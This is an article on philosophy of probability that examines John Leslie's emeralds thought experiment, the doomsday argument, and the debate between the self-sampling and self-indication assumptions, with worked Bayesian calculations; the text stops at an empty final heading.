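# John Leslie's emeralds thought experiment and the self-sampling assumption

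## The emeralds case and the objection it answers

Emeralds is a thought experiment about what a person who does not know the date should believe about it. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie presented it in *The End of the World* (1996), his book on human extinction. Nick Bostrom later quoted and named it in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom used it to support the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the principle that one should reason as if one were a random sample from a set of observers. Leslie never formulated that principle. He used Emeralds to defend the doomsday argument against one objection. According to this argument, our place in the order of human births should raise our confidence that relatively few humans will ever live.

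### The case and the bet

The experiment's designers settle the plan in advance. Three people each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, when a different set of people is alive, five thousand people each receive one. You have one of the emeralds. You know the plan, including both numbers, but not whether you live in the earlier century or the later one. Which century should you bet on?

Leslie bets on the later century. If every recipient bet on the earlier one, he writes in the passage Bostrom quotes, there would be "five thousand losers and only three winners"; if they all bet on the later one, those numbers would be reversed. You have no information that sets you apart from the other recipients, so the sensible bet is the one that would win for nearly all of them.

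The quoted passage recommends a bet but gives no probability. It suggests a credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, of 5000/5003 (about 99.94%) that you are in the later century. This figure comes from treating each of the 5,003 places in the experiment as equally likely to be yours and adding up those in the later century. A credence carries more information than a choice of bet. If the plan had provided for only four emeralds in the later century, more people would still win than lose by betting on that century, but the credence would be 4/7, or about 57%, and nobody should stake much on it.

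The 99.94% probability reflects your ignorance of which period you live in. Nobody in the story picks you at random from the 5,003 people and assigns you to a period, and your ancestry may have determined when you would be born. Leslie stipulates your ignorance, which is artificial because a newspaper would end it.

You are also certain of the experiment's history. Suppose a historian wrote it all down, with the dates and the name of every recipient, and you had forgotten your own name. You could memorize the whole account and still not know which part of it you were living through. Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like, a self-locating belief. The emeralds case isolates this kind of belief because exactly 5,003 people receive emeralds whichever century you are in, and the only open question is where you are among them.

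Leslie liked to argue by counting how many people would be right and how many wrong. In *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), a newspaper article published the month before the book came out, he supposed that 100,000 technological civilisations of roughly equal size will arise during the lifetime of the universe. If everyone in them believed that they lived in the earliest, only about one in 100,000 would be right, so nobody should be quick to believe it.

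Mark Greenberg distrusted this way of arguing in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, his review of the book for the London Review of Books. He pointed out that proportions in a population can be a bad guide to the chances of any one member. A larger share of Floridians than of Georgians may die each year, even though every individual would be safer in Florida, because so many Floridians are old. The warning is fair, but it does little to weaken Emeralds. The Florida figures mislead because people differ in age, and age affects the risk of death. A recipient of an emerald has no comparable information, since Leslie has stipulated away every clue to the century. The warning matters more for real people, who know a good deal about their place in history.

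### The doomsday argument

If all human beings, past and future, were numbered in order of birth, your number would be your birth rank. You know roughly what it is. For people alive at the start of the twenty-first century, it is about 60 billion, by the estimate in Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. You do not know how many people will be born after you.

Leslie's informal version of the argument compares two futures. If the human race dies out soon, our position in its history is fairly ordinary, because the population has grown so steeply that, on Leslie's figures, roughly one in ten of all the humans born so far is alive today. If the race instead survives for many more centuries at its present size or spreads across the galaxy, we belong to a tiny early minority, perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer than one in ten million. Leslie holds that we should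 be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional when early extinction, through war or environmental collapse, is quite believable and would make us ordinary. Our birth rank is therefore some evidence for early extinction.

The doomsday argument adjusts an estimate of the risk of extinction that must come from elsewhere, such as a study of nuclear arsenals, engineered diseases and the climate. It does not set a date for the end or, taken alone, make an early end probable. After reviewing the known dangers, Leslie was inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and he raised it to 40% because of the argument.

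The idea began with the physicist Brandon Carter, who in the 1970s introduced the anthropic principle, which says that observers can find themselves only in times and places where observers can exist. In *Anthropic Prediction* (1994), Leslie recounts that Carter explored the doomsday theme in a 1983 lecture but left it out of the printed text, apart from a hint about man-made ecological disaster in the discussion that follows. Leslie heard rumours of the idea from another physicist, Frank Tipler, and published his own account in 1989. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography on the far future, lists that account as the first exposition in print. The physicist Holger Nielsen published a version in the same year, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott found another independently and published it in 1993.

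Carter published little on the doomsday argument, so scholars have disagreed about how far Leslie's argument is also Carter's. According to Leslie, Carter confirmed in a letter that Leslie's version represents Carter's reasoning correctly. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, which reconstructs the argument from Carter's published work on other topics, treats the familiar balls-and-urns version as an oversimplification. Carter's published examples compare rival scientific theories, whereas the urn versions compare two possible outcomes, humanity ending early or ending late.

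### Bayes's rule and the names in the hat

Leslie's version rests on Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of new evidence. The rule needs two ingredients. The first is the prior, the credence one gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the revised credence, or posterior, is

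P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

The numerator is the probability that H is true and the evidence turns up. The denominator is the probability that the evidence turns up, whether H is true or false.

Leslie illustrates the rule with a hat full of names, one of which is yours. Before anyone draws, you think there is a 2% probability that the hat holds ten names and a 98% probability that it holds a thousand. Someone then draws names at random, and yours comes out among the first three. With ten names in the hat the chance of this was 3/10. With a thousand it was only 3/1000. The posterior probability of ten names is therefore

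(0.02 × 3/10) / (0.02 × 3/10 + 0.98 × 3/1000) = 0.006 / 0.00894, or about 67%.

Among 100,000 such hats, 2,000 hold ten names, and your name comes out among the first three in 600 of them. The other 98,000 hold a thousand names, and your name comes out that early in 294 of them. Your name therefore comes out among the first three in 894 hats, and 600 of those, about 67%, are small. Small hats are rare, but each is a hundred times more likely than a large one to produce this result.

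The evidence only multiplies the odds by that factor of a hundred, which here turns 2 to 98 into 200 to 98. Someone who initially gave the small hat one chance in ten thousand would finish at only about 1% after the same draw. Leslie presents the doomsday argument as a shift in probability because how worried someone ends up depends heavily on how worried they were to begin with.

Leslie often describes the evidence in such cases as being "exceptionally early", but Greenberg showed that this is imprecise. Suppose an urn holds either 20 or 40 names and yours is drawn twentieth. That is in the middle of the longer sequence, yet it doubles the odds that the urn holds 20 names rather than 40, because the chance of being drawn twentieth is 1/20 with 20 names and 1/40 with 40. The update depends only on how probable the observation is on each hypothesis, not on how typical the position seems.

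In Leslie's analogy, the names in the hat stand for all the humans who will ever live, and the early draw stands for a low birth rank. If the comparison holds, our birth rank is evidence for a short human history, just as the early draw was evidence that the hat held few names.

### People who are not yet born

The comparison with drawing names from a hat has an obvious weak point. All the names are in the hat when the drawing starts, but the people of the distant future do not exist yet, so it is hard to see how anyone now alive could count as a draw from a collection that includes them.

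Bostrom records that Leslie offered Emeralds as a response to "one objection against the Doomsday argument", but he does not specify the objection. It is most likely the complaint that future humans cannot yet observe their positions in time, which fits Emeralds best among the complaints that Leslie's 1994 article lists as mistaken. The others include that nobody used a hat to decide when they would be born, that everybody is extraordinary in some way, that Stone Age people could have reasoned their way to the same gloomy conclusion, that our genes are of kinds common only around the 1990s, and that we know we live in the 1990s and would be equally sure of it whatever we thought about the future. If Leslie had only wanted to show that a person should bet on belonging to the larger of two groups, he could have put three people in one building and five thousand in another. Instead, he separated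 the groups by centuries and made sure that nobody belonged to both.

The objection is that only people who already exist can find themselves at any point in history. Someone born in the year 3000 is not now wondering about birth ranks, so when I find that I live in the 1990s, I could not have found myself to be anyone later. My early position is therefore no more surprising if trillions of people are still to come than if there will be none. Since the likelihood is the same on both hypotheses, Bayes's rule leaves the prior unchanged.

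Under this principle, someone holding an emerald should ignore people who do not exist yet. If she lives in the earlier century, the five thousand do not exist yet, but if she lives in the later one, they do. She therefore cannot tell whether to ignore them without knowing the date, which is what she is trying to work out. If she leaves them out to be safe, she has no reason to prefer the later century and may as well toss a coin, even though she knows that all but three of the people who will ever be in her position live in that century. If every recipient reasoned this way, about half would lose their bets, whereas nearly all would win if they bet on the later century.

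Anyone who agrees with Leslie about the bet must therefore accept that the sizes of the two groups should affect a person's belief about which time they live in, even though one group will be dead before the other is born. They cannot leave people out of the count merely because those people do not exist yet. Emeralds seems to answer that one objection.

An opponent of the doomsday argument can accept all this and still raise another objection from Leslie's list, that we, unlike the recipient, know what century it is. She has to take the unborn into account because, for all she knows, she is one of the five thousand. In Greenberg's version of the objection, anyone who considers the doomsday argument must be alive at the time, whether the human race ends soon or late, so discovering that one is alive now cannot favour either hypothesis. The emeralds case does not answer this objection, because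 it works only while the recipient doesn't know the date.

The hat case is closer to our situation in this respect, because you know when your name was drawn and treat that as evidence about how many names there are. But all the names were in the hat from the start. In Emeralds, the people live in different centuries, but the total is known to be 5,003. The doomsday argument requires a case in which people live at different times and nobody knows how many there will be.

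## From the bet to the self-sampling assumption

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) turned Leslie's kind of reasoning into a general rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers called your reference class. If you know that 30% of the observers in this class are left-handed, and you have no evidence about your own handedness, your credence that you are left-handed should be 30%.

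The words "as if" matter because SSA does not require that observers were actually selected by a random process. Richard Gott, one of the independent discoverers of the doomsday argument, had proposed a similar principle on which your location among intelligent observers is "picked at random". Bostrom asked who or what did the picking. The phrase would be accurate if God threw darts at a map of the universe and created a body wherever one landed, but nobody has evidence of such a process. SSA is a rule for assigning credences, and it leaves open which observers belong in the class and whether they should all carry equal weight. Bostrom's doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), began with a single class of all observers who will ever have existed and allowed smaller classes only in a later chapter, whereas the wording in the book allows them from the start.

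### The prisoners in the dungeon

Bostrom's case for SSA in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* starts with a simpler story than Emeralds. In Dungeon, the whole world is a dungeon with 100 cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but can't see their own cell's colour. Bostrom thinks each prisoner should be 90% confident that her cell is blue, because 90% of the prisoners are in blue cells, and he reports that most people he has asked agree.

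Leslie's argument might persuade someone who disagreed. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 of them win. If they think the two colours equally likely and toss coins, only about 50 win. Bostrom considers this argument incomplete because other betting rules do as well or better by the same test. Imagine a list that gives the correct colour for each prisoner by name, such as red for Harry Smith and blue for Geraldine Truman. If everyone bets by the list, all 100 win.

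But nobody in the dungeon knows which list to use, because the prisoners know the proportion of blue cells but nothing that connects a name with a colour. Every possible way of pairing names with colours has its own list, and a prisoner who picks one at random does no better than by tossing a coin. Even if the prisoners considered only lists with 90 blues and ten reds, a random choice would give them 82 wins on average, fewer than the 90 they would get by all betting on blue.

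A cruder rule is to be certain of whichever colour most of the cells have. Prisoners who follow it all bet on blue, so 90 of them win, as many as under SSA. We therefore cannot distinguish a credence of 90% from one of 100% by counting winners. But a prisoner who was certain would accept a bet on blue at any odds. If she then stepped outside and saw that her cell was red, she could not correct her belief using Bayes's rule, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

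Certainty would be just as costly in Emeralds. If every recipient were sure they were in the later century and risked 10,000 to win 1, the 5,000 winners would gain 5,000 in total and the three losers would lose 30,000.

### A fair price for the group

Bostrom repairs the argument by considering how much money is won or lost, as well as how many people win. He assumes that all the participants should have the same credence, since their evidence does not differ in any relevant way. Only one shared credence prevents a bookmaker from guaranteeing a profit from them as a group. He says the argument also applies to Emeralds, where the calculation is short.

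Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if its holder is in the later century and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in the later century is p should regard p as a fair price, and should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. A bookmaker sells one ticket to every recipient. Together they pay 5003p and collect 5000, so their combined gain is

5000 − 5003p

If p is above 5000/5003, this is negative and the group loses. If p is below 5000/5003, the bookmaker buys tickets from the recipients instead. They now receive 5003p and pay out 5000, so they lose again. At a price of 1/2, for example, they receive 2,501.5 and pay 5,000, a loss of 2,498.5. At a price of 1, they buy the tickets and lose 3. The bookmaker cannot be sure of a profit only if

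p = 5000/5003,

which is the credence that SSA gives. The bookmaker makes everyone the same offer, and so needs no information that the recipients lack.

### What one recipient should believe

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In the usual argument, one person accepts all the bets, and her certain loss is evidence of a fault in her beliefs. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it remains open how beliefs relate to betting prices and what exactly is wrong with facing a sure loss.

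In Emeralds the guaranteed loss falls on the group. A recipient who sells a ticket for 1/2 loses 1/2 if she is in the later century and gains 1/2 if she is in the earlier one, so she has no guaranteed loss herself. She can agree that the 5,003 recipients will certainly lose 2,498.5 between them and still question whether that matters to her own decision. She should expect to bear an average share of the loss only if she is as likely to be any one recipient as any other, and this is what the argument was supposed to establish.

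The group's fair price can also differ from what its members believe their tickets are worth. If the three earlier recipients all saw a newspaper, they would know that their tickets were worthless, yet the group would still break even if all 5,003 people paid 5000/5003. A recipient who cared only about the group's total could also insist on that price without having any opinion about which century she was in.

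Betting odds can be a misleading guide to credence even when only one person is betting. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, argue that someone who thinks a claim has a probability of 1/2 should accept an even bet on it only under certain conditions. They discuss Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether experimenters wake a person once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Christopher Hitchcock had inferred from her fair betting odds that her credence in heads should be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb reject this inference because she makes the same bet twice if the coin lands tails, so the amount at stake depends on the outcome.

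This problem does not arise in Emeralds, where each recipient makes one bet whichever century she is in. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* similarly argues that odds and credences differ in Sleeping Beauty but not in the case of Dr. Evil, who learns that he has an exact duplicate and cannot tell which of the two he is. Emeralds is closer to the Dr. Evil case. A recipient's own fair price is probably a good guide to her credence, but the group's total does not determine what her own price should be.

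Bostrom also argues that if the experiment ran many times, an individual participant could avoid an expected loss against a shrewd outsider only by setting her odds in accordance with SSA. This is true if she finds herself in a blue cell in about 90% of the runs. If her jailers always returned her to the same red cell, she would lose money by following SSA. The argument therefore works only if the prisoners are shuffled between runs, although Bostrom holds that the original case needs no shuffling. Repetition is even harder to imagine in Emeralds, since the same person would have to be born repeatedly in different centuries.

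He gives a better reason that does not involve betting. He considers a series of dungeons in which 91, 92 and eventually all 100 cells are blue. A prisoner in the last dungeon can deduce that her cell is blue, and her confidence should plausibly approach certainty as the number of red cells falls to zero. The same reasoning works in Emeralds if the number of early recipients falls from three to two, then one, then none. Someone who divided her credence equally between the two centuries as long as there were any early recipients would have to jump from 50% to 100% when the last one disappeared. This gives a single recipient a reason to be nearly certain that she is in the later century, though it does not prove that the right figure is exactly 5000/5003.

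### People who live at different times

All the prisoners in Dungeon exist at the same time. Bostrom uses Emeralds to argue that a reference class can also include people who live at different times. A recipient who left the five thousand out of her reference class would give zero credence to being one of them, even though she might later discover that she is.

This is a strong argument for putting all 5,003 recipients in the class, and it does not depend on how anyone bets. Giving them all equal weight requires a further assumption.

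Adding other people to the class doesn't change the answer in Emeralds. Suppose the class contains all N people who ever live, with equal weight. The probability of being a later recipient is 5000/N, and the probability of being any recipient is 5003/N. You know that you have an emerald, so you divide the first probability by the second. N cancels, leaving 5000/5003.

Bostrom makes a similar point about Dungeon. If polar bears replaced the humans in ten of the blue cells, a human prisoner's credence in blue should fall to 80/90, whether or not bears count as observers, because she knows she is not a bear. The boundaries of the reference class matter only when the number of observers is in doubt.

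### The missing lottery

Nobody draws lots to decide when people will be born, as jailers could to fill the cells of a dungeon. But Bostrom thinks that a lottery is unnecessary even in Dungeon. The prisoners might have chosen their own cells before someone spun a wheel to decide which to paint red. They might have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, or the laws of nature might dictate who is where. The case requires only what he calls "low-octane subjective uncertainty". As long as a prisoner cannot work out the colour of her cell from how she came to be in it, her credence in blue should be 90%.

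In his London Review of Books review, Greenberg argued that the doomsday argument requires random selection. Drawing ball number 3 from an urn that holds either ten balls or a hundred is evidence for ten only if every ball had an equal chance of being drawn. If balls 11 to 100 are heavier and always sink out of reach, drawing ball 3 is no evidence about how many there are. Nobody has selected us from all past, present and future humans by a method that gave each an equal chance, and Greenberg considers it a serious error to treat whoever happens to be at hand as a random sample.

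He also pointed out that a choice can be random in one respect and not in another. If you choose a square foot of England at random and find the nearest person, that person will probably be in the countryside, even though most English people live in towns. Emeralds has the same ambiguity. If a process had picked one of the two centuries at random and then a recipient from that century, the chance of the later century would be 1/2. If it had picked one recipient at random from all 5,003, the chance would be 5000/5003. Without any such process, it is not obvious why the recipient should prefer the larger figure.

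The philosopher of science Elliott Sober raised a similar objection to Leslie, who had used everyday examples to defend comparisons with urns. Suppose an arrow hits you as you walk around a small island, and you wonder whether the archer aimed at you. Leslie suggested that you could imagine an urn with a slip of paper for every square foot of the island to work out how unlikely the hit would be by luck alone. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Sober accepts this use of an urn because it represents something real, the archer's tendency to shoot at random. But he argues that nothing has a tendency to "randomly assign me a temporal location".

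Sober treats a sampling assumption as an empirical claim that can be false. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and belonged to the American Philosophical Association as an adult. If Leslie's reasoning applied to organisations of equal age that still exist, the ones that people joined earlier in life should tend to disappear sooner, but Sober sees no such tendency.

Bostrom's appeal to uncertainty answers part of this objection. People can have reasonable credences even when no chance process is involved. For someone who has never looked up the thousandth decimal digit of pi, a credence of about one in ten that it is a 7 seems sensible, although mathematics fixes the digit. Likewise, a recipient of an emerald can be more or less confident about her century without supposing that anything assigned her to it.

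A recipient's uncertainty alone does not justify dividing her credence equally among people rather than equally between centuries. The best reason to count people is the argument about the disappearing early emeralds, because it applies to a single recipient and assumes no lottery. Sober could still consistently refuse to give any precise probability without a chance process to support it, but this would leave a recipient with no advice about a bet that nearly everyone in her situation would win.

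### Green balls and the principle of indifference

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, asks what observers have to do with the answer. He replaces the people in Emeralds with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. You have one ball but do not know which group it came from. If you treat it as a random sample from all the green balls, your credence that it came from the larger group is 5000/5003, as in Emeralds.

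Burock calls the rule behind this calculation the General Sampling Assumption. Under this rule, someone who knows of no selection mechanism should reason as if an object were a random sample from its reference class. SSA is then the same rule applied to observers, and he sees no reason to give them a separate principle.

Burock also doubts that the general rule is secure. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If someone tosses a coin to choose a box and shows you a marble from it, the probability that it came from the fuller box is 1/2. If she chooses one marble at random from all 101, the probability is 100/101. When you do not know which method she used, you have to make an assumption. He describes random sampling in SSA as "a euphemism for applying the classical interpretation of probability", the old practice of dividing the possibilities into equally likely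 cases.

That practice relies on the principle of indifference, under which you give two hypotheses the same credence if you have no reason to prefer either. But the answer can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Burock cites a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. If you join two random points on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint, the probability is 1/2. If you choose the midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the probability is 1/4.

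A remark Bostrom made more than twenty years before Burock wrote suggests a difference between the balls and the people. If you hear that a Mr. Ping sees a red room, what you can infer depends on why you heard about him rather than Mr. Pong, who sees a green one. Your own observations don't have to reach you through such a report. The green ball is like Mr. Ping, because something selected it for you over the other 5,002. If you learned that someone had first chosen between the two groups by tossing a coin, you would have to change your credence to 1/2. No comparable selection has to take place for a recipient of an emerald to discover that she is herself.

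The group-loss argument also works differently in the two cases. In the ball case, only one person needs to have a green ball, so there may be only one bet and no group to lose money. In Emeralds, 5,003 people all face the same question. Giving each green ball to a different person would turn the ball case into Emeralds, with balls in place of gems. Observers matter to this argument because they can bet and be wrong, and Bostrom notes that a rock cannot.

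Bostrom also denies that SSA is just a restricted version of the principle of indifference. He grants that a mild form of the principle gives the right answer in Dungeon, but he thinks that in general it is either empty or inconsistent. It rules out almost nothing if any personal inclination counts as a reason to prefer one hypothesis, and it leads to contradictions if only objectively significant statistical data count. The principle is also mainly about what to believe when you are ignorant of something, whereas SSA gives the probability of being a certain kind of observer if the world is a certain way. Bostrom intends SSA to apply even to people who have always known who they are.

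That difference is real, but it has no effect in Emeralds. The number of recipients is fixed, so a recipient who is indifferent about which of them she is reaches the same credence as she would by using SSA. Burock is therefore right that the case does not support a special principle for observers, although the known numbers make the recipient's credence less arbitrary than an answer to Bertrand's puzzle. SSA goes beyond indifference only when someone who knows her own position uses that position as evidence about how many people there will be.

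## When the number of people is unknown

A recipient in Emeralds knows the whole history of the experiment except her own place in it. Two changes bring the case closer to the doomsday argument. In one, she knows a fact about herself but not the whole plan, and in the other, chance determines the number of recipients.

### Two Batches

Leslie made the first change himself, in a later passage of *The End of the World*. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* quotes the passage and calls the case Two Batches. There is a firm plan to rear three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another century, many centuries later. You learn that you are one of these people, and you know that you are female, but you don't know which sex the large batch was. Leslie thinks you should conclude that it was almost certainly female.

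To put a number on this, suppose that before considering your own sex you think the planners were equally likely to make the large batch male or female. If it was female, 5,000 of the 5,003 people are women, so SSA gives a probability of 5000/5003 that you would be a woman. If it was male, the probability is 3/5003. By Bayes's rule, your credence that the large batch was female should be

(1/2 × 5000/5003) / (1/2 × 5000/5003 + 1/2 × 3/5003) = 5000/5003.

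The figure is the same as in Emeralds, but the woman in Two Batches is unsure what the planners did, and she uses a fact about herself as evidence.

Leslie anticipates the objection "My genes are female, so I have to observe myself to be female". The objector argues that her sex is no evidence about the sizes of the batches if she could never have found herself to be male. Leslie replies that if all 5,003 people bet that the large batch shared their own sex, only three would lose. This is true whichever sex the planners chose for the large batch, so people can see that the policy works without knowing the plan.

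Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, explains what is wrong with a similar objection about dates of birth. Suppose a poker player who believes that everything happens by necessity gets ten royal flushes in a row. On his view, no other cards were possible, but his opponents should still suspect him of cheating. Likewise, even if you could not have been male, it may still have been improbable, given only the plan, that you would be in the smaller batch.

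Bostrom concludes that one reference class can contain both men and women. If it contained only women, the probability of being female would be 1 under both hypotheses, and your credence would stay at 1/2. But Two Batches has exactly 5,003 people under both hypotheses.

### A coin decides whether the five thousand exist

The coin variant, a version of Emeralds built for this reference, removes that restriction. Before anyone gets an emerald, the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, three people receive emeralds in the earlier century and nobody else ever does. If it lands heads, the same three people receive emeralds, and five thousand more people come into existence in the later century and also receive them. You have an emerald and know these rules, but at first you don't know which century you are in. Then you learn that it is the earlier one. How confident should you be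 that the coin landed tails?

Take SSA first, with all the recipients as the reference class. Before you learn the century, your credence in tails is 1/2, because the coin is fair. If it landed tails, you were certain to be early. If it landed heads, the probability was 3/5003. Your credence in tails should therefore rise to

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/5003) = 5003/5006, or about 99.94%.

The main rival to this reasoning is the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. In its usual form, you multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. There are three recipients on tails and 5,003 on heads, so your credence in tails starts at 3/5006, or about 0.06%. Learning that you are early then multiplies the odds of tails by 5003/3, as it does under SSA, and your credence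 returns to 1/2.

| Credence | SSA, all recipients | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, before you learn the century | 50% | 0.06% |
| Later century, before you learn the century | 49.97% | 99.88% |
| Tails, once you know you are early | 99.94% | 50% |

SIA and SSA disagree only about the starting probability of heads. Under SIA, having an emerald at all is strong evidence for heads, while under SSA it is no evidence, because someone would have one whether the coin landed heads or tails.

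SSA and SIA give the same answer in the original Emeralds. The number of recipients is 5,003 whichever century you are in, so SIA multiplies both possibilities by the same number and leaves the credence at 5000/5003. The two principles also agree in Two Batches. Someone who accepts Leslie's bet can therefore adopt either one.

The 99.94% figure also depends on excluding everyone without an emerald from the reference class. Suppose the class includes 60 billion other people who exist however the coin lands. The probability of being an early recipient is then 3 in 60,000,000,003 on tails and 3 in 60,000,005,003 on heads. These are nearly equal, so SSA, too, gives almost exactly 1/2 once you know you are early. Enlarging the class made no difference in Emeralds, but here it removes almost all of the shift towards tails. To keep the 99.94% figure, a defender of SSA has to justify the narrow class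 or stipulate that the recipients are the only people who ever live.

Bostrom's Incubator avoids the difficulty by taking place in an otherwise empty world. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one room, containing a man with a black beard. On heads it also creates a second room, containing a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black. This raises your credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA, and from 1/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

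Bostrom uses the case to argue against a third answer, that your credence in tails should be 1/2 both before and after you see your beard. If the beard had been white, you would have known that the coin landed heads. Since that discovery would have raised your credence in heads, the other possible discovery must lower it. Likewise, in the coin variant, you can't start at 1/2, plan to become certain of heads if you turn out to be late, and stay at 1/2 if you turn out to be early. Learning that your beard isn't white, or that you are early, must therefore raise your credence in tails. It does so under both SSA and SIA, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Bostrom's answer to the one that ends at 1/2.

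### Counting winners over many runs

Leslie's test of counting winners worked in Emeralds because anyone could calculate beforehand how many people would win under each policy. Nobody can do this for a single run of the coin variant. If the three early recipients all bet on tails, they all win or all lose, depending on the coin. A bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from them, so the argument from a sure group loss does not apply.

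Repeating the experiment gives a count that goes against SSA. In a thousand runs, the coin lands tails about 500 times and heads about 500 times. Each run has three early recipients, so about half of the 3,000 early recipients are in tails runs. Suppose they all paid SSA's fair price, 5003/5006, for a ticket worth 1 if their coin landed tails. They would pay about 2,998 in total and collect about 1,500. Bradley and Leitgeb warn that Sleeping Beauty's fair odds are misleading because she bets more often when the coin lands one way than the other. That warning does not help SSA here, because three early recipients bet whichever way the coin lands.

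Leslie was willing to accept this mismatch. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, quotes him as holding that in such cases "we must reject the intuition" that probabilities should match the bets that would win most over endless repetitions. A defender of SSA has a good reason to agree, because repeating the experiment changes the population. If the experiment is run a thousand times, the recipients from every run belong in the reference class, and SSA itself gives about 1/2 to someone who learns that she is early. The 99.94% figure applies only if the experiment happens once, so there are no long-run results for it to conflict with.

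The reply is consistent, but it makes your credence about your own coin depend on how other people's coins land. If there are two independent runs, with all their recipients in the reference class, SSA gives an early recipient a credence of about 99.8% that her own coin landed tails. The figure approaches 1/2 as the number of runs grows, even if they take place in galaxies that can never communicate. Olum objects to this dependence on remote regions. He adds that if the coin toss were a quantum event, the answer would depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur and both sets of people exist, so even defenders of the doomsday argument would give 1/2.

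An SSA defender might instead measure accuracy by the proportion of people in each run who are right, rather than by the total number. The early recipients are everyone in a tails run but only three of the 5,003 people in a heads run. Someone who wants to maximize the average proportion should therefore give the early recipients' errors more weight in tails runs than in heads runs, by a ratio of 5,003 to 3, which is SSA's ratio. Someone who wants to maximize the total number of people who are right should weight each person's error equally.

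Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that purely self-locating credences encode practical goals in a similar way, and that rationality does not require any particular assignment of them. The choice between proportions and totals fits her view well. But an early recipient betting her own money has little reason to care less about losing it because five thousand strangers will be born after her death.

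### The case for SIA

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, credit Dennis Dieks with first using this kind of reasoning against the doomsday argument, in 1992. They credit Kopf, Krtous and Page with first showing that the two effects cancel exactly. Dieks has had reservations about SIA as a general principle. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), he argues that our ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history.

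On this view, someone in the coin variant who knows she is early and gives a fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing tails has already taken the date into account. She shouldn't treat the 1/2 as a probability she assigned before learning the date and adjust it again. If 1/2 is right once she knows the century, working backwards with Bayes's rule gives a probability of 3/5006 for tails before she knew it. She then reaches the same numbers as SIA without assuming it.

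The physicist Olum defends the principle. In his main example, God tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten people or a thousand, in numbered rooms, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. Olum compares two ways of recruiting people for such an experiment from a large pool. Being chosen is evidence that the experimenter needed many people if she chose them all at random, but not if she guaranteed you a place however the coin landed. SSA treats your existence as if it were guaranteed in this way.

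Olum points out that not everyone can be guaranteed a place in both outcomes. If the large group exists, at most ten of its thousand members could have had that guarantee, and the others would be wrong to reason as though they had it. In the coin variant, too, only three people could have been sure of an emerald. The random method treats all subjects alike, as the story does before anyone learns a room number or a date. This objection is a serious difficulty for SSA, though it rests on an analogy between coming into existence and winning a place from a pool of candidates. Leslie rejected that analogy, and the coin variant has no pool of people waiting to be created.

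Olum also gives an argument that needs no pool. In it, the number of people who receive emeralds on tails falls from three to two, then one, then none, while the number on heads stays at 5,003. Before learning the century, an SSA reasoner gives tails a credence of 1/2 as long as at least one person would receive an emerald on tails, and zero once nobody would. Under SIA, her credence falls from 3/5006 to 2/5005, to 1/5004 and then to zero. When Bostrom reduced the number of red cells in Dungeon to zero, he relied on a similar requirement that credence change smoothly. Anyone persuaded by that argument has some reason to be troubled by SSA's jump from 1/2 to zero.

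A defender can answer that taking away red cells in Dungeon changes the proportion of prisoners who are in them, whereas in the coin variant the proportion of tails recipients who hold emeralds stays at 100% as long as there is at least one recipient. Whether this difference explains the jump or merely describes it depends on whether existence can be evidence.

Adelstein argues that every alternative to SIA has the same problem. Suppose a larger population does not make your existence more likely. You would certainly be early in the small population but probably not in the large one, so learning that you are early is evidence for the small one. The only way to cancel this shift is to give the large population a prior advantage, as SIA does. He concludes that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with stranger predictions about future chance events.

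Adelstein argues against trying to avoid the problem by narrowing the reference class to people who are already alive. He imagines an Adam who does not yet know that he is the first human. This Adam has to allow that he might be one of Adam's billions of descendants, so learning that he is Adam is evidence against their existence. The argument is persuasive for someone who really does begin in ignorance, like the emerald recipient, but weaker for people who have always known roughly when they live, because they have to imagine an ignorance they never had.

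### The Presumptuous Philosopher

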